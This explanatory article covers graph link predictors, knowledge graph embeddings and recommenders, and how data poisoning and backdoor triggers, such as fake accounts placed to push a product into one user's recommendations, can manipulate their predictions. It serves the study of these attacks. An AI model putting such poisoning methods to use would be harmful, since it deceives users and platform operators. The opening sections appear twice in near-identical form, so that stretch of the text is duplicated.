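# Backdoors and targeted poisoning in link prediction, knowledge graph embeddings and graph recommenders

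## What do link predictors, knowledge graph embeddings and graph recommenders compute?

Link prediction uses a network's recorded connections to estimate which other pairs of its members are connected or will become connected. Social networks use it to suggest friends, shops use it to suggest products, and maintainers of large fact databases use it to fill gaps. *A Survey on GNN-based Link Prediction* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines the task in terms of the observed links and the larger set of true links that contains them. A link predictor takes the observed links and returns a yes or no, or a probability, for pairs whose status is unknown.

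Graph neural networks score links between nodes, knowledge graph embeddings score facts about two entities, and graph recommenders score matches between a user and an item. All of them learn from data that outsiders can often add to, and an attacker who alters that data can change the scores the models normally compute. In targeted poisoning, the attacker permanently pushes one chosen prediction up or down. The attacker can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular pattern (the trigger) is present in the input.

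### Graphs and message passing

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges that each join two nodes. Many graphs also attach a list of numbers, called features, to every node. Cora, a small graph that researchers often use as a test case, has 2,708 scientific papers as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges. Each paper has 1,433 features, which record the words it contains. In real graphs, most pairs of nodes have no edge. Cora has about 3.7 million possible pairs of papers, and only about one in 675 has an edge.

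The oldest link predictors score pairs of nodes by counting. The common-neighbours rule, for example, gives two nodes a higher score the more neighbours they share, because two people with many mutual friends probably know each other. Newer models learn a short vector of numbers for each node, called an embedding, and compare these vectors.

A graph neural network computes its embeddings by message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, wrote down a general form that covers at least eight earlier models. In each round, every node $v$ collects a message from each neighbour $w$, sums the messages, and updates its own vector $h_v$:

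$$m_v = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_w, e_{vw}), \qquad h_v^{\text{new}} = U(h_v, m_v)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $e_{vw}$ holds any features of the edge between $v$ and $w$. Training sets the parameters of the functions $M$ and $U$. The vectors start as the node features. After two rounds, a node's vector depends on everything up to two steps away, so adding one edge changes the vectors of nearby nodes even if the model's parameters stay the same.

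*Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), the version that matters most here. Each node counts as its own neighbour. The message from $w$ to $v$ is $w$'s vector divided by $\sqrt{d_v d_w}$, where $d_v$ and $d_w$ are the two nodes' numbers of neighbours, each counting itself. The update multiplies the sum of the messages by a learned weight matrix and then, in most layers, sets negative entries to zero. The division keeps a node with thousands of neighbours from dominating the sums those neighbours compute.

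Averaging over neighbours makes the representations of linked nodes more similar. This helps when the graph has homophily, the tendency of similar nodes to be linked. Citation graphs have a lot of it because papers mostly cite others on the same subject. Homophily doesn't always hold, however. Kipf and Welling warned that edges "need not necessarily encode node similarity", and criticised earlier methods for assuming in their training objective that linked nodes are similar.

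### The graph auto-encoder

The standard link predictor in the attack literature is the graph auto-encoder, or GAE, from a second paper by the same pair, Kipf and Welling's *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders* (2016). It has two parts. The encoder is a two-layer GCN, which turns the features and edges into one vector $z_u$ per node. The decoder takes the inner product of two such vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up) and squeezes the result into a probability:

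$$p_{uv} = \sigma(z_u \cdot z_v), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

An inner product of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, an inner product of 0 gives 0.5, and −2 gives 0.12. Two nodes get a high score when their vectors are long and point the same way.

Training needs examples of both answers. Real edges supply the positives. For negatives, the usual recipe is negative sampling: draw random pairs that have no edge and treat them as false. Sun, Dai and Wu (2024), in *Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks*, describe the common choice of one sampled non-edge for every real edge. Training then minimises

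$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{(u,v)\in E^+} \log p_{uv} + \sum_{(u,v)\in E^-} \log (1-p_{uv})\Big)$$

where $E^+$ holds the real edges, $E^-$ the sampled non-edges, and $N$ is the size of the two together. A real edge that the model scores at 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one that it scores at 0.1 adds 2.3. (Kipf and Welling's original used every pair and gave the real edges extra weight, which serves the same purpose.) Nobody has checked that the negatives are false. They are pairs for which the data record no edge, and some may be exactly the missing links that the model is supposed to find.

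To test the model, Kipf and Welling hid 10% of the citation links before training, added an equal number of random unlinked pairs, and measured how well the scores separated the links from the unlinked pairs. Their main measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen link scores higher than a randomly chosen unlinked pair, with ties counting half. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On Cora, the GAE reached 0.910 with node features and 0.843 without them.

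These numbers make the model look somewhat better than it is. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a yes-or-no answer also needs a cut-off, such as $p > 0.5$. Half of the test pairs are real edges, whereas almost none of the pairs in the whole graph are. Even without an attack, a predictor that wrongly accepts 5% of non-edges would do fairly well on the balanced test but predict some 180,000 false links across all the pairs in Cora.

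Three variants of the GAE turn up again and again as victims. They all keep the inner-product decoder and change what happens to the embeddings:

- **VGAE**, the variational version, has the encoder produce a mean and a variance for each node and draws the node's vector from that distribution. The loss includes a penalty for straying from a standard bell curve.
- **ARGA** adds a second small network, a discriminator, to the plain GAE. The discriminator learns to tell the embeddings from random draws out of a bell curve, and the encoder learns to make that impossible.
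- **ARVGA** does the same to the VGAE.

Pan, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Regularized Graph Autoencoder for Graph Embedding*, report an AUC of 0.924 on Cora for both of their adversarial variants, compared with 0.910 for the GAE and 0.914 for the VGAE. "Adversarial" here refers to training the encoder against a discriminator, not to resisting attackers.

The GAE dates from 2016 but is still a reasonable stand-in for current link predictors. In *Reconsidering the Performance of GAE in Link Prediction*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tuned a GAE carefully and added some modern training tricks, and it came first or second on every benchmark they list. They also derived why it does so well, and the derivation is directly relevant to the attacks.

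Take a stripped-down encoder with one round of message passing and no nonlinearity. Node $i$'s vector is then a weighted sum $\sum_p \alpha_{ip} x_p$ of the input vectors of its neighbours, and node $j$'s is $\sum_q \alpha_{jq} x_q$. Their inner product expands into a sum over all pairs $(p, q)$ of $\alpha_{ip}\alpha_{jq}(x_p \cdot x_q)$. If the inputs have length one and are at right angles to each other, every term with $p \neq q$ vanishes, which leaves

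$$z_i \cdot z_j = \sum_{r \in N(i)\cap N(j)} \alpha_{ir}\alpha_{jr}$$

This is a weighted version of an old link prediction rule, counting common neighbours. With the GCN's weights, each shared neighbour $r$ contributes $1/(d_r\sqrt{d_i d_j})$, so a shared neighbour with few other connections counts for more than a hub. The sum is zero for two nodes with no common neighbour, but connecting one new node to both makes it positive, even in a model that nobody has poisoned. Real GAEs have learned weights and overlapping features, so the result is only approximate for them, but I expect most of them to show the same tendency.

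### Knowledge graphs

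## What do link predictors, knowledge graph embeddings and graph recommenders compute?

Link prediction uses the recorded links in a network to estimate which other pairs of members are linked or will be. Social networks use it to suggest friends, shops to suggest products, and maintainers of large fact databases to fill in missing facts. *A Survey on GNN-based Link Prediction* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines the task using two sets of links, the observed links and the larger set of true links that contains them. A link predictor takes the observed links and returns a yes or no, or a probability, for pairs whose status is unknown.

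Graph neural networks predict links between nodes, knowledge graph embeddings predict facts about two entities, and graph recommenders predict matches between a user and an item. All of them learn from data that outsiders can often add to. An attacker who alters this data can permanently raise or lower one chosen prediction, which is called targeted poisoning. The attacker can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Both attacks work through the models' normal calculations.

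### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. Many graphs also attach a list of numbers, called features, to every node. Cora, a small graph that researchers often use as a test case, has 2,708 scientific papers as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges. Each paper has 1,433 features, which record the words it contains. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers, so only one pair in roughly 675 has an edge.

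The oldest link predictors score pairs of nodes by counting. The common-neighbours rule, for example, gives a pair a higher score the more neighbours they share, because two people with many mutual friends probably know each other. Newer models learn a short vector of numbers (an embedding) for each node and compare the vectors.

A graph neural network computes its embeddings by message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, wrote down a general form that covers at least eight earlier models. In each round, every node $v$ collects a message from each neighbour $w$, sums the messages, and updates its own vector $h_v$:

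$$m_v = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_w, e_{vw}), \qquad h_v^{\text{new}} = U(h_v, m_v)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $e_{vw}$ holds any edge features. Training sets the parameters of $M$ and $U$. The vectors start as the node features. After two rounds, a node's vector depends on everything up to two steps away, so adding an edge changes the vectors of nearby nodes even if the model's parameters stay fixed.

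The most important version here is the graph convolutional network (GCN). Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, count each node as its own neighbour. The message from $w$ to $v$ is $w$'s vector divided by $\sqrt{d_v d_w}$, where $d$ is a node's number of neighbours, itself included. The update multiplies the sum of these messages by a learned weight matrix and then, in most layers, sets negative entries to zero. The division keeps a node with thousands of neighbours from dominating their vectors.

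Averaging over neighbours gives linked nodes similar representations. This helps when the graph has homophily, the tendency of similar nodes to link to each other. Citation graphs have a good deal of it, since papers mostly cite papers on their own subject. But Kipf and Welling pointed out that edges "need not necessarily encode node similarity", and they saw a limitation in earlier methods whose training objective assumed that linked nodes are similar.

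### The graph auto-encoder

The basic link predictor in the attack literature is the graph auto-encoder, or GAE, which comes from a second paper by the same pair, Kipf and Welling's *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders* (2016). Its encoder is a two-layer GCN, which turns the features and edges into one vector $z_u$ per node. Its decoder takes the inner product of two such vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up) and squeezes the result into a probability:

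$$p_{uv} = \sigma(z_u \cdot z_v), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

An inner product of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, an inner product of 0 gives 0.5, and −2 gives 0.12. Two nodes get a high score when their vectors are long and point the same way.

Training needs examples of both answers. Real edges supply the positives. For negatives, the usual recipe is negative sampling: draw random pairs that have no edge and treat them as false. Sun, Dai and Wu (2024), in *Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks*, describe a version with one sampled non-edge for every real edge. Averaged over the examples, the loss that training minimises is

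$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{(u,v)\in E^+} \log p_{uv} + \sum_{(u,v)\in E^-} \log (1-p_{uv})\Big)$$

where $E^+$ holds the real edges, $E^-$ the sampled non-edges, and $N$ is the size of the two together. A real edge that the model scores at 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one that it scores at 0.1 adds 2.3. (Kipf and Welling gave the real edges extra weight instead of sampling, which serves the same purpose.) Nobody has checked that the negatives are false. They are pairs for which the data record no edge, and some may be exactly the missing links that the model is supposed to find.

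Kipf and Welling hid 10% of the citation links before training, then tested how well the model's scores separated those links from an equal number of random unlinked pairs. Their first measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hidden link scores higher than a randomly chosen unlinked pair, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On Cora, the GAE reached 0.910 with node features and 0.843 without them.

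These numbers make the model look somewhat better than it is. AUC measures only the order of the scores, so a yes-or-no prediction also needs a cut-off, such as $p > 0.5$. Half of the test pairs are real edges, but almost none of the possible pairs in the full graph are. A clean predictor that wrongly accepts 5% of non-edges does fairly well on the balanced test, but across all the pairs in Cora it would predict about 180,000 false links without any attack.

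Researchers often attack three variants of the GAE alongside the original. All keep the inner-product decoder but treat the embeddings differently. In the variational version, VGAE, the encoder produces a mean and a variance for each node and draws the node's vector from that distribution, and the loss penalises distributions that differ from a standard normal distribution. ARGA adds a second small network, a discriminator, to the plain GAE. The discriminator learns to distinguish embeddings from random draws from a normal distribution, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. ARVGA adds a discriminator to the VGAE in the same way. *Adversarially Regularized Graph Autoencoder for Graph Embedding* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2018) reports an AUC of 0.924 on Cora for both ARGA and ARVGA, about 0.01 higher than for the GAE and VGAE. "Adversarially" in the title refers to the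 contest between encoder and discriminator, not to resisting attackers.

The GAE dates from 2016 but is still a reasonable stand-in for current practice. In *Reconsidering the Performance of GAE in Link Prediction*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that, with careful tuning and some modern training tricks, a GAE came first or second on every benchmark they list. They also derived what its score measures, which bears directly on the attacks.

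Take a stripped-down encoder with one round of message passing and no nonlinearity. Node $i$'s vector is then a weighted sum $\sum_p \alpha_{ip} x_p$ of its neighbours' input vectors, and node $j$'s is $\sum_q \alpha_{jq} x_q$. Their inner product expands into a sum over all pairs $(p, q)$ of $\alpha_{ip}\alpha_{jq}(x_p \cdot x_q)$. If the inputs have length one and stand at right angles to each other, every term with $p \neq q$ vanishes, which leaves

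$$z_i \cdot z_j = \sum_{r \in N(i)\cap N(j)} \alpha_{ir}\alpha_{jr}$$

This is a weighted count of common neighbours, an old rule for predicting links. With the GCN's weights, each shared neighbour $r$ contributes $1/(d_r\sqrt{d_i d_j})$, so one with few other connections counts for more than a hub. For two unlinked nodes with no common neighbour, the sum is zero. Connecting a new node to both makes the sum positive, even if the model was never poisoned. The formula is only approximate for real GAEs, which have learned weights and overlapping features, but a new shared neighbour probably still raises the score in most of them.

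### Knowledge graphs

Each edge in a knowledge graph has a direction and a type, and is written as a triple of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Albert Einstein, Profession, Scientist). A knowledge graph embedding learns one vector for every entity and, in the simpler models, one for every relation. A scoring function then combines a triple's three vectors into a plausibility score. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo, 2024) describes this score as a signal of how likely the triple is to be true. Training typically requires only that recorded triples score higher than unrecorded ones, so the scores are safer to read as a ranking than as probabilities.

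The best-known scoring function is TransE, from Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*. It treats a relation as a step through space: start at the head, add the relation vector, and a true triple should land you near the tail. The score is the distance $d(\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{t})$, and smaller is better. For negatives, TransE uses corrupted triples, made by replacing either the head or the tail (never both) with a random entity. The loss for a true triple and its corrupted partner is

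$$\max\big(0,\; \gamma + d(\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{t}) - d(\mathbf{h}'+\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{t}')\big)$$

which falls to zero once the corrupted triple is worse by at least the margin $\gamma$. Entity vectors must keep length one, since otherwise training could shrink the loss just by inflating them.

In a two-dimensional example, Marie Curie is (0.8, 0.6), Warsaw is (0.6, 0.8), Cairo is (0.8, −0.6), and the relation *bornIn* is (−0.3, 0.3). Curie plus *bornIn* gives (0.5, 0.9). Summing the absolute differences in each coordinate, the distance from that point to Warsaw is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the distance to Cairo is 0.3 + 1.5 = 1.8. With a margin of 1, the loss is max(0, 1 + 0.2 − 1.8) = 0, so training does not change these vectors.

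*Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (Yang, Yih and colleagues, 2014) proposed DistMult, which multiplies embeddings instead of adding them as TransE does. Its score is $\sum_i h_i r_i t_i$, and a higher score means a more plausible triple. With the same entities and *bornIn* = (1, 2), the true triple scores 0.8·1·0.6 + 0.6·2·0.8 = 1.44, and the false one scores 0.64 − 0.72 = −0.08.

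| Triple | TransE distance (lower is better) | DistMult score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| (Marie Curie, bornIn, Warsaw) | 0.2 | 1.44 |
| (Marie Curie, bornIn, Cairo) | 1.8 | −0.08 |
| (Warsaw, bornIn, Marie Curie) | 1.0 | 1.44 |

The last row shows a weakness of DistMult. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result, so a fact and its reverse always get the same score, and a city born in a scientist is rated as plausible as the scientist born in the city. *Knowledge Base Completion* (2017) calls this symmetry "clearly unrealistic". TransE has difficulty with relations that have many correct tails, because the embeddings of all those tails must lie near the single point $\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{r}$.

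To test these models, researchers hide the tail of a held-out triple, score every entity in the graph in its place, and record the rank of the right answer. They then do the same for the head. Hits@k is the share of cases in which the right answer ranks in the top $k$. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average of one divided by the rank. For example, ranks of 1, 4 and 20 give a Hits@10 of 2/3 and an MRR of (1 + 0.25 + 0.05)/3 = 0.43. MRR is most sensitive to changes near the top of the ranking. A drop from first place to second lowers a case's reciprocal rank by 0.5, while a drop from 50th to 100th lowers it by only 0.01.

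Other correct answers can outrank the one under test, so Bordes and colleagues also report a filtered rank, which removes from the list every other triple already in the dataset. On FB15k, an extract of the Freebase database with 14,951 entities, TransE's Hits@10 was 34.9% raw and 47.1% filtered. Tuning affects results about as much as the scoring function does. Yang and colleagues got 53.9% from their own implementation of TransE on the same data, against 57.7% for DistMult. Later researchers raised DistMult's results further by retuning alone, so a difference of a few points between two embedding models is weak evidence that one is better.

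### Recommenders

A graph recommender represents its records as a graph in which users are one set of nodes, items are the other, and an edge means that a user clicked, bought or rated an item. Recommending items is then a form of link prediction, because the recommender predicts missing user-item edges.

He, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *LightGCN*, reduced the graph neural network for this task to almost nothing. Users and items have no features here, only identities, so each starts with a freely learned vector $e^{(0)}$. In each layer a user's vector becomes the weighted sum of the vectors of that user's items, and an item's vector the same sum over its users:

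$$e_u^{(k+1)} = \sum_{i \in N(u)} \frac{e_i^{(k)}}{\sqrt{|N(u)|\,|N(i)|}}$$

LightGCN has no weight matrices or nonlinearity. Removing both from an earlier model had improved its accuracy. Each user's or item's final vector is the average of its vectors from all layers, and the score of a user-item pair is the inner product of their final vectors. Training takes an item the user chose and one they didn't, and pushes the chosen item's score above the other's.

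The recommender scores every item the user has not yet interacted with and shows the $K$ highest as a top-$K$ list. Only the order of the scores matters, so an item enters the list once it outscores the item in last place. Recall@20 is the share of a user's held-out items that appear in a list of 20, and NDCG@20 gives more credit for hits near the top. On the Gowalla dataset, which has 40,981 items, LightGCN's recall@20 was about 0.18.

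Two layers are enough for users to influence one another. He and colleagues worked out the strength with which user $v$ pulls on user $u$:

$$c_{v \to u} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|N(u)|\,|N(v)|}} \sum_{i \in N(u)\cap N(v)} \frac{1}{|N(i)|}$$

Suppose two users have each chosen four items and share exactly one. The pull is 0.125 if nobody else has chosen the shared item, and 0.00125 if 200 people have chosen it in total. An account therefore has the most pull on a user when its history is short and overlaps with the user's on items few people have chosen.

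Clicks and friendships also arrive over time. Models of changing graphs take them as input in one of two forms, which Huang, Poursafaei and colleagues (2024) define in *UTG*. A snapshot sequence is a series of whole graphs recorded at regular intervals, such as weekly. A continuous-time graph is a stream of individual edges, each with a timestamp.

### Training data as evidence

Link predictors, knowledge graph embeddings and graph recommenders all turn observed edges into scores for unobserved ones, so their training data are also the evidence for each prediction. An image classifier, by contrast, learns from one set of pictures and then judges a new picture by its pixels. A graph auto-encoder uses edges both as examples in its loss and as paths for passing messages when it scores a pair, and LightGCN uses clicks in the same two ways. A knowledge graph embedding no longer needs the graph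 after training, but its vector for Marie Curie still depends on the triples that mention her and, indirectly, on those that mention her neighbours. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) note in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* that Freebase took some of its facts from user-submitted wiki contributions, and that adding or deleting a few facts can shift an entity's vector and so change the plausibility the model assigns to a fact that is not in the graph.

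## What counts as a backdoor when the output is an edge?

A backdoored link predictor gives the attacker's chosen answer for a pair of nodes when the trigger is present, and otherwise predicts what an honestly trained model would. Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Backdoor*, wrote these two requirements as equations for models that classify whole graphs. Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Link-Backdoor*, adapted them to links:

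$$\hat f(\hat G, E_T) = \hat T, \qquad \hat f(G) = f(G)$$

Here $f$ is a model trained on clean data and $\hat f$ is the same kind of model trained on poisoned data. $G$ is the clean graph, $\hat G$ is that graph with the trigger added, $E_T$ is the target pair, and $\hat T$ is the state the attacker wants for it, linked or unlinked. The definition also limits how many edges and features the trigger may change.

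Other papers keep the first condition and vary the second. *Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction* (2025) requires the two models to agree on every pair in the clean graph. Sun and colleagues require agreement only on the target pair, before the attacker attaches the trigger. Their condition allows the model to be wrong about every other pair, but it still requires the changed prediction to depend on the trigger, which is what makes the attack a backdoor. If the model links A and B with or without the trigger, the attacker has only changed one prediction permanently.

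Neither condition includes $f(\hat G, E_T)$, the clean model's prediction when the trigger is present. A trigger that also works on the clean model can satisfy both, so a high success rate doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

### One pair, attacked three ways

Suppose a shop lets accounts follow each other, and its recommender passes messages over both follows and purchases. Ana has no interest in a certain lamp, and the model gives the pair (Ana, lamp) a low score, but the lamp's seller wants it on her list of recommendations.

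In an evasion attack, the seller waits until the shop has trained its model, then opens an account that follows Ana and buys the lamp. Ana and the lamp now have a neighbour in common, which tends to raise their score even in a clean model. The model's parameters don't change, and the score falls back if the shop deletes the account.

Targeted poisoning happens before training. The seller opens thirty accounts and uses them to buy the lamp together with things Ana already owns. The model then learns parameters that put the lamp on her list without any further action by the seller.

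For a backdoor, the seller also acts before training but doesn't change any data about Ana or the lamp. The seller picks thirty other pairs, each made up of a user account the seller controls and an unrelated product. For each pair, the seller adds a false purchase of the product by the user, and a second account with an odd profile that follows the user and buys the product. The model learns to predict a purchase whenever an account with that profile is linked to both the user and the product. Ana's list stays normal until the seller has such an account follow her and buy the lamp. The same method should also work later on other customers.

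| Attack | Changes the training data | Changes the input at prediction time | When the lamp is on Ana's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | no | yes | while the new edges are there |
| Targeted poisoning | yes | no | until the shop retrains on clean data |
| Backdoor | yes | yes | while the trigger is there |

An evasion attack and the activation of a backdoor can add the same edges. When they do, only the model's training history differs, so the triggered prediction alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Zheng and colleagues also distinguish them by how the changes are chosen, since a backdoor uses a preset trigger while an evasion attack has to optimise its changes against the model. This distinction often holds, but it isn't a good test because Xi and colleagues tailor their backdoor triggers to each graph.

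The example also assumes that the recommender recomputes its vectors from the current graph. If a model looks up stored vectors for Ana and the lamp instead, a new account cannot change its output, so targeted poisoning is the only one of these attacks that works on it.

### Why triggers for nodes and graphs don't carry over

Most research on graph backdoors is about classifying nodes or whole graphs. *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024), a survey, lists *Link-Backdoor* as the work that extended backdoors to edges. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (October 2025) still described existing graph backdoors as either node-level or graph-level. Methods designed for node or graph classification need substantial changes before they work on links.

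**The target is a pair.** Unlike a node classifier, which labels a single node's vector, a link predictor compares the vectors of two nodes. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Refined Edge Usage of Graph Neural Networks for Edge Prediction* that ordinary message passing computes each node's vector without regard to the node it will be compared with. A trigger attached only to Ana could still raise her score with the lamp, but it would shift her vector the same way for every comparison, so her scores with many other products would change too. To single out one pair, the attacker needs to affect both endpoints. Zheng and colleagues do this by making the two target nodes part of the trigger, together with the nodes they inject.

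Even a trigger on both endpoints doesn't isolate the pair completely. If one trigger node connects to A, B, C and D to forge the links A–B and C–D, then A and C also share it. A node attached to 27 separate pairs has 54 neighbours, which form 1,431 possible pairs, of which the attacker wanted only 27.

**Edges usually have no features.** *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) attacks node classifiers by altering selected features of the target node. An attacker targeting an edge usually has to build the trigger out of extra nodes, their edges and their features instead. The trigger's strength then depends on how many other neighbours the endpoints have. In the common-neighbour formula for the simplified GAE, a new node $r$ that connects only to $i$ and $j$ has $d_r = 3$, counting itself, and contributes $1/(3\sqrt{d_i d_j})$. This is 0.083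 if $d_i$ and $d_j$ are both 4 and 0.003 if both are 100, so by this formula well-connected nodes are harder targets.

In link prediction, changing the label for nodes A and B from "no link" to "link" means adding the edge A–B to the training data. *Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction* does this by moving the pair from the negative examples to the positive ones. In node classification, by contrast, labels and edges are separate data, so an attacker can relabel a physics paper as biology without changing any citations.

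Depending on the victim's software, the false edge may then also carry messages between A and B. In PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library for graph neural networks, `torch_geometric.transforms.RandomLinkSplit` by default uses the training edges both as labels and for message passing. *Pitfalls in Link Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) studied how this affects ordinary link predictors, with no attacker involved. A model that receives messages along the edge it has to predict tends to memorise that edge instead of learning to infer it from its surroundings. Accuracy then suffers at test time, when the edge is missing.

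The same problem probably weakens backdoors. During training, a poisoned pair has both the trigger and the false edge between its nodes, so the model can fit the false label from that edge and learn little about the trigger. At attack time, the target pair has only the trigger. Keeping the false edge out of message passing should therefore produce a stronger backdoor, but an attacker who only supplies data doesn't control that setting.

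**A trigger designed for a whole graph can miss the target pair.** In *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) attacked graph classifiers by replacing the connections among a few randomly chosen nodes of a training graph with a fixed pattern and changing the label of the whole graph. Random placement can work there because a graph classifier pools the vectors of all nodes into one. A link predictor such as the GAE does not pool them, and a five-node trigger placed at random in Cora has about one chance in 367,000 of including both endpoints of a given pair. In *Dyn-Backdoor*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2021) similarly argue that, in graphs that change over time, shifting a graph's global features may not change the target link. Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild graph-classification triggers around the target pair before they could test them on links.

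**Training and attack take place in the same graph.** Link prediction is usually transductive, meaning the model trains on one graph and then predicts missing edges in it. The attacker therefore has to return to a graph that somebody else maintains and attach the trigger to nodes that may belong to other people. This is easy on a network where anyone can follow anyone, but it may fail where users have to accept a friend request first. In graph classification, by contrast, every graph is an independent sample, as PyTorch Geometric's *Dataset Splitting* explains. An attacker can poison some of the training graphs and later submit a new graph that already contains the trigger, such as a record of the attacker's own transactions.

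Node classification is often transductive too, so this difficulty isn't unique to edges. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025) treats it as a separate weakness of earlier graph backdoors and calls their activation "inefficient and unreliable" even after the attacker has planted them.

Working in one graph also makes the second condition of the definition harder to apply. The poisoned edges remain after training unless someone removes them, so the clean graph $G$ may exist only in the experiment. The terminology can also mislead. The evaluation in *Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction* is transductive in the usual sense, because the nodes at the ends of the test edges are not new. The paper calls it inductive because the test edges themselves are absent from training.

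### What the attacker wants

Most attacks on link predictors try to create a link, meaning they make the model predict an edge between two unconnected nodes. Others try to hide a link that the model would otherwise predict. Chen and colleagues do both. Zheng and colleagues' method can only create links, which they list as a limitation.

Hiding is harder in a static graph partly because of negative sampling. An attacker can put a false link into the data by adding an edge, but cannot write a false non-link, because deleting the edge A–B only makes the pair eligible as a negative example. On Cora, with one non-edge sampled per training edge, a single round of sampling has about a 1 in 800 chance of picking any given non-edge. The models that Chen and colleagues attack instead predict the entire next snapshot of the graph, so for them a missing edge is itself a label.

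A link is either present or absent, so an attacker can plant only two different outputs. *BadImplant* (2026) puts several triggers into one graph classifier, each leading to a different class. The equivalent for an ordinary link predictor would be one trigger that creates links and another that hides them.

Recommenders and knowledge graph embeddings return rankings, so the attacker aims to change a rank. The first condition then becomes something like "the lamp is among Ana's top 10 items when the trigger is present", which can be much harder to meet than a yes-or-no condition. On Cora, for example, a 5% error rate on non-edges gives a typical paper about 135 false partners, and a forged link that scores just above the cut-off could rank below all of them.

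### What the attacker can reach

Researchers usually describe the attacker's access as white-box or black-box. In the white-box attack of Zheng and colleagues, the attacker knows the victim model's structure and parameters while it trains. After the first 100 rounds, their algorithm recomputes the trigger at regular intervals and feeds the new version back into the training data. This effectively requires access to the training run itself, which is far more than a user who uploads data would have.

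In their black-box version, the attacker can change part of the training data but knows nothing about the model. The attacker optimises the trigger on a surrogate, a different link predictor trained for the purpose, and hopes it also works on the target model. Sun and colleagues need no surrogate because they choose the trigger's features by counting how often each feature occurs in the graph.

However, "black-box" describes the attacker's knowledge of the model, not the data. To count features across all nodes, the attacker needs read access to the whole training graph. *Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction* also gives its attacker the training data, and argues that this fits open or crowdsourced graphs. That seems right for a public citation network, but it is much less plausible for a private social network, where an outsider sees only a small part of the graph.

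Xi and colleagues instead consider an attacker who takes a pre-trained graph neural network, changes its parameters and passes it on to users who build their own classifier on top. The attacker doesn't need to know which classifier the users choose or how they fine-tune the system. Users get little protection from checking their own training data, because the backdoor is already in the model.

### How papers measure success

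The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of triggered pairs that receive the attacker's chosen prediction, divided by the number of pairs attacked. Papers differ on which pairs count. Sun and colleagues divide by all attacked pairs. Zheng and colleagues describe counting only pairs the clean model gets right. Suppose an attacker targets 200 unlinked pairs, of which the clean model already wrongly links 40. With the trigger, the poisoned model links those 40 and 120 others. The ASR is 160/200 = 80% by the first method and 120/160 = 75% by the second.

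Chen and colleagues add a step for graphs that change over time. For each target link, they compute the share of timestamps at which the attack succeeds, again counting only timestamps that the clean model predicts correctly. Their ASR is the average of these shares over all target links. An ASR of 90% could therefore mean that the attack always succeeds on 90% of the links and never on the rest, or that it succeeds on every link at 90% of the counted timestamps.

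Average misclassification confidence (AMC) is the model's average score on the successful attacks, so it shows how narrowly they succeeded. A higher AMC is better for an attacker trying to create a link, and a lower AMC is better for one trying to hide a link. Against the GAE on Cora, Zheng and colleagues report an ASR of 81% and an AMC of 0.61, which corresponds to an inner product of only about 0.46. If the cut-off is 0.5, a typical forged link scored only slightly above it. AMC leaves out failures, so an attack that succeeds once in a hundred tries with a score of 0.99 has an AMC of 0.99.

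The usual measure for the second condition is the benign performance drop (BPD), which is the clean model's AUC on untouched data minus the backdoored model's. Sun and colleagues report a BPD of −1.30 percentage points for the GAE on Cora at a poisoning rate of 1%, meaning that the backdoored model did slightly better than the clean one. Poisoning probably didn't improve the model much, since the two models were trained separately and differences of about a point can easily come from chance.

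BPD is also a much weaker test than the equation $\hat f(G) = f(G)$. Two models can have the same AUC and disagree about many individual pairs. A test on Cora uses about 543 hidden links and as many unlinked pairs. If poisoning permanently moved one of those unlinked pairs from the bottom of the ranking to the top, AUC would fall by less than 0.002. BPD therefore can't distinguish a backdoor from targeted poisoning of a few pairs. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to score the target pairs without the trigger.

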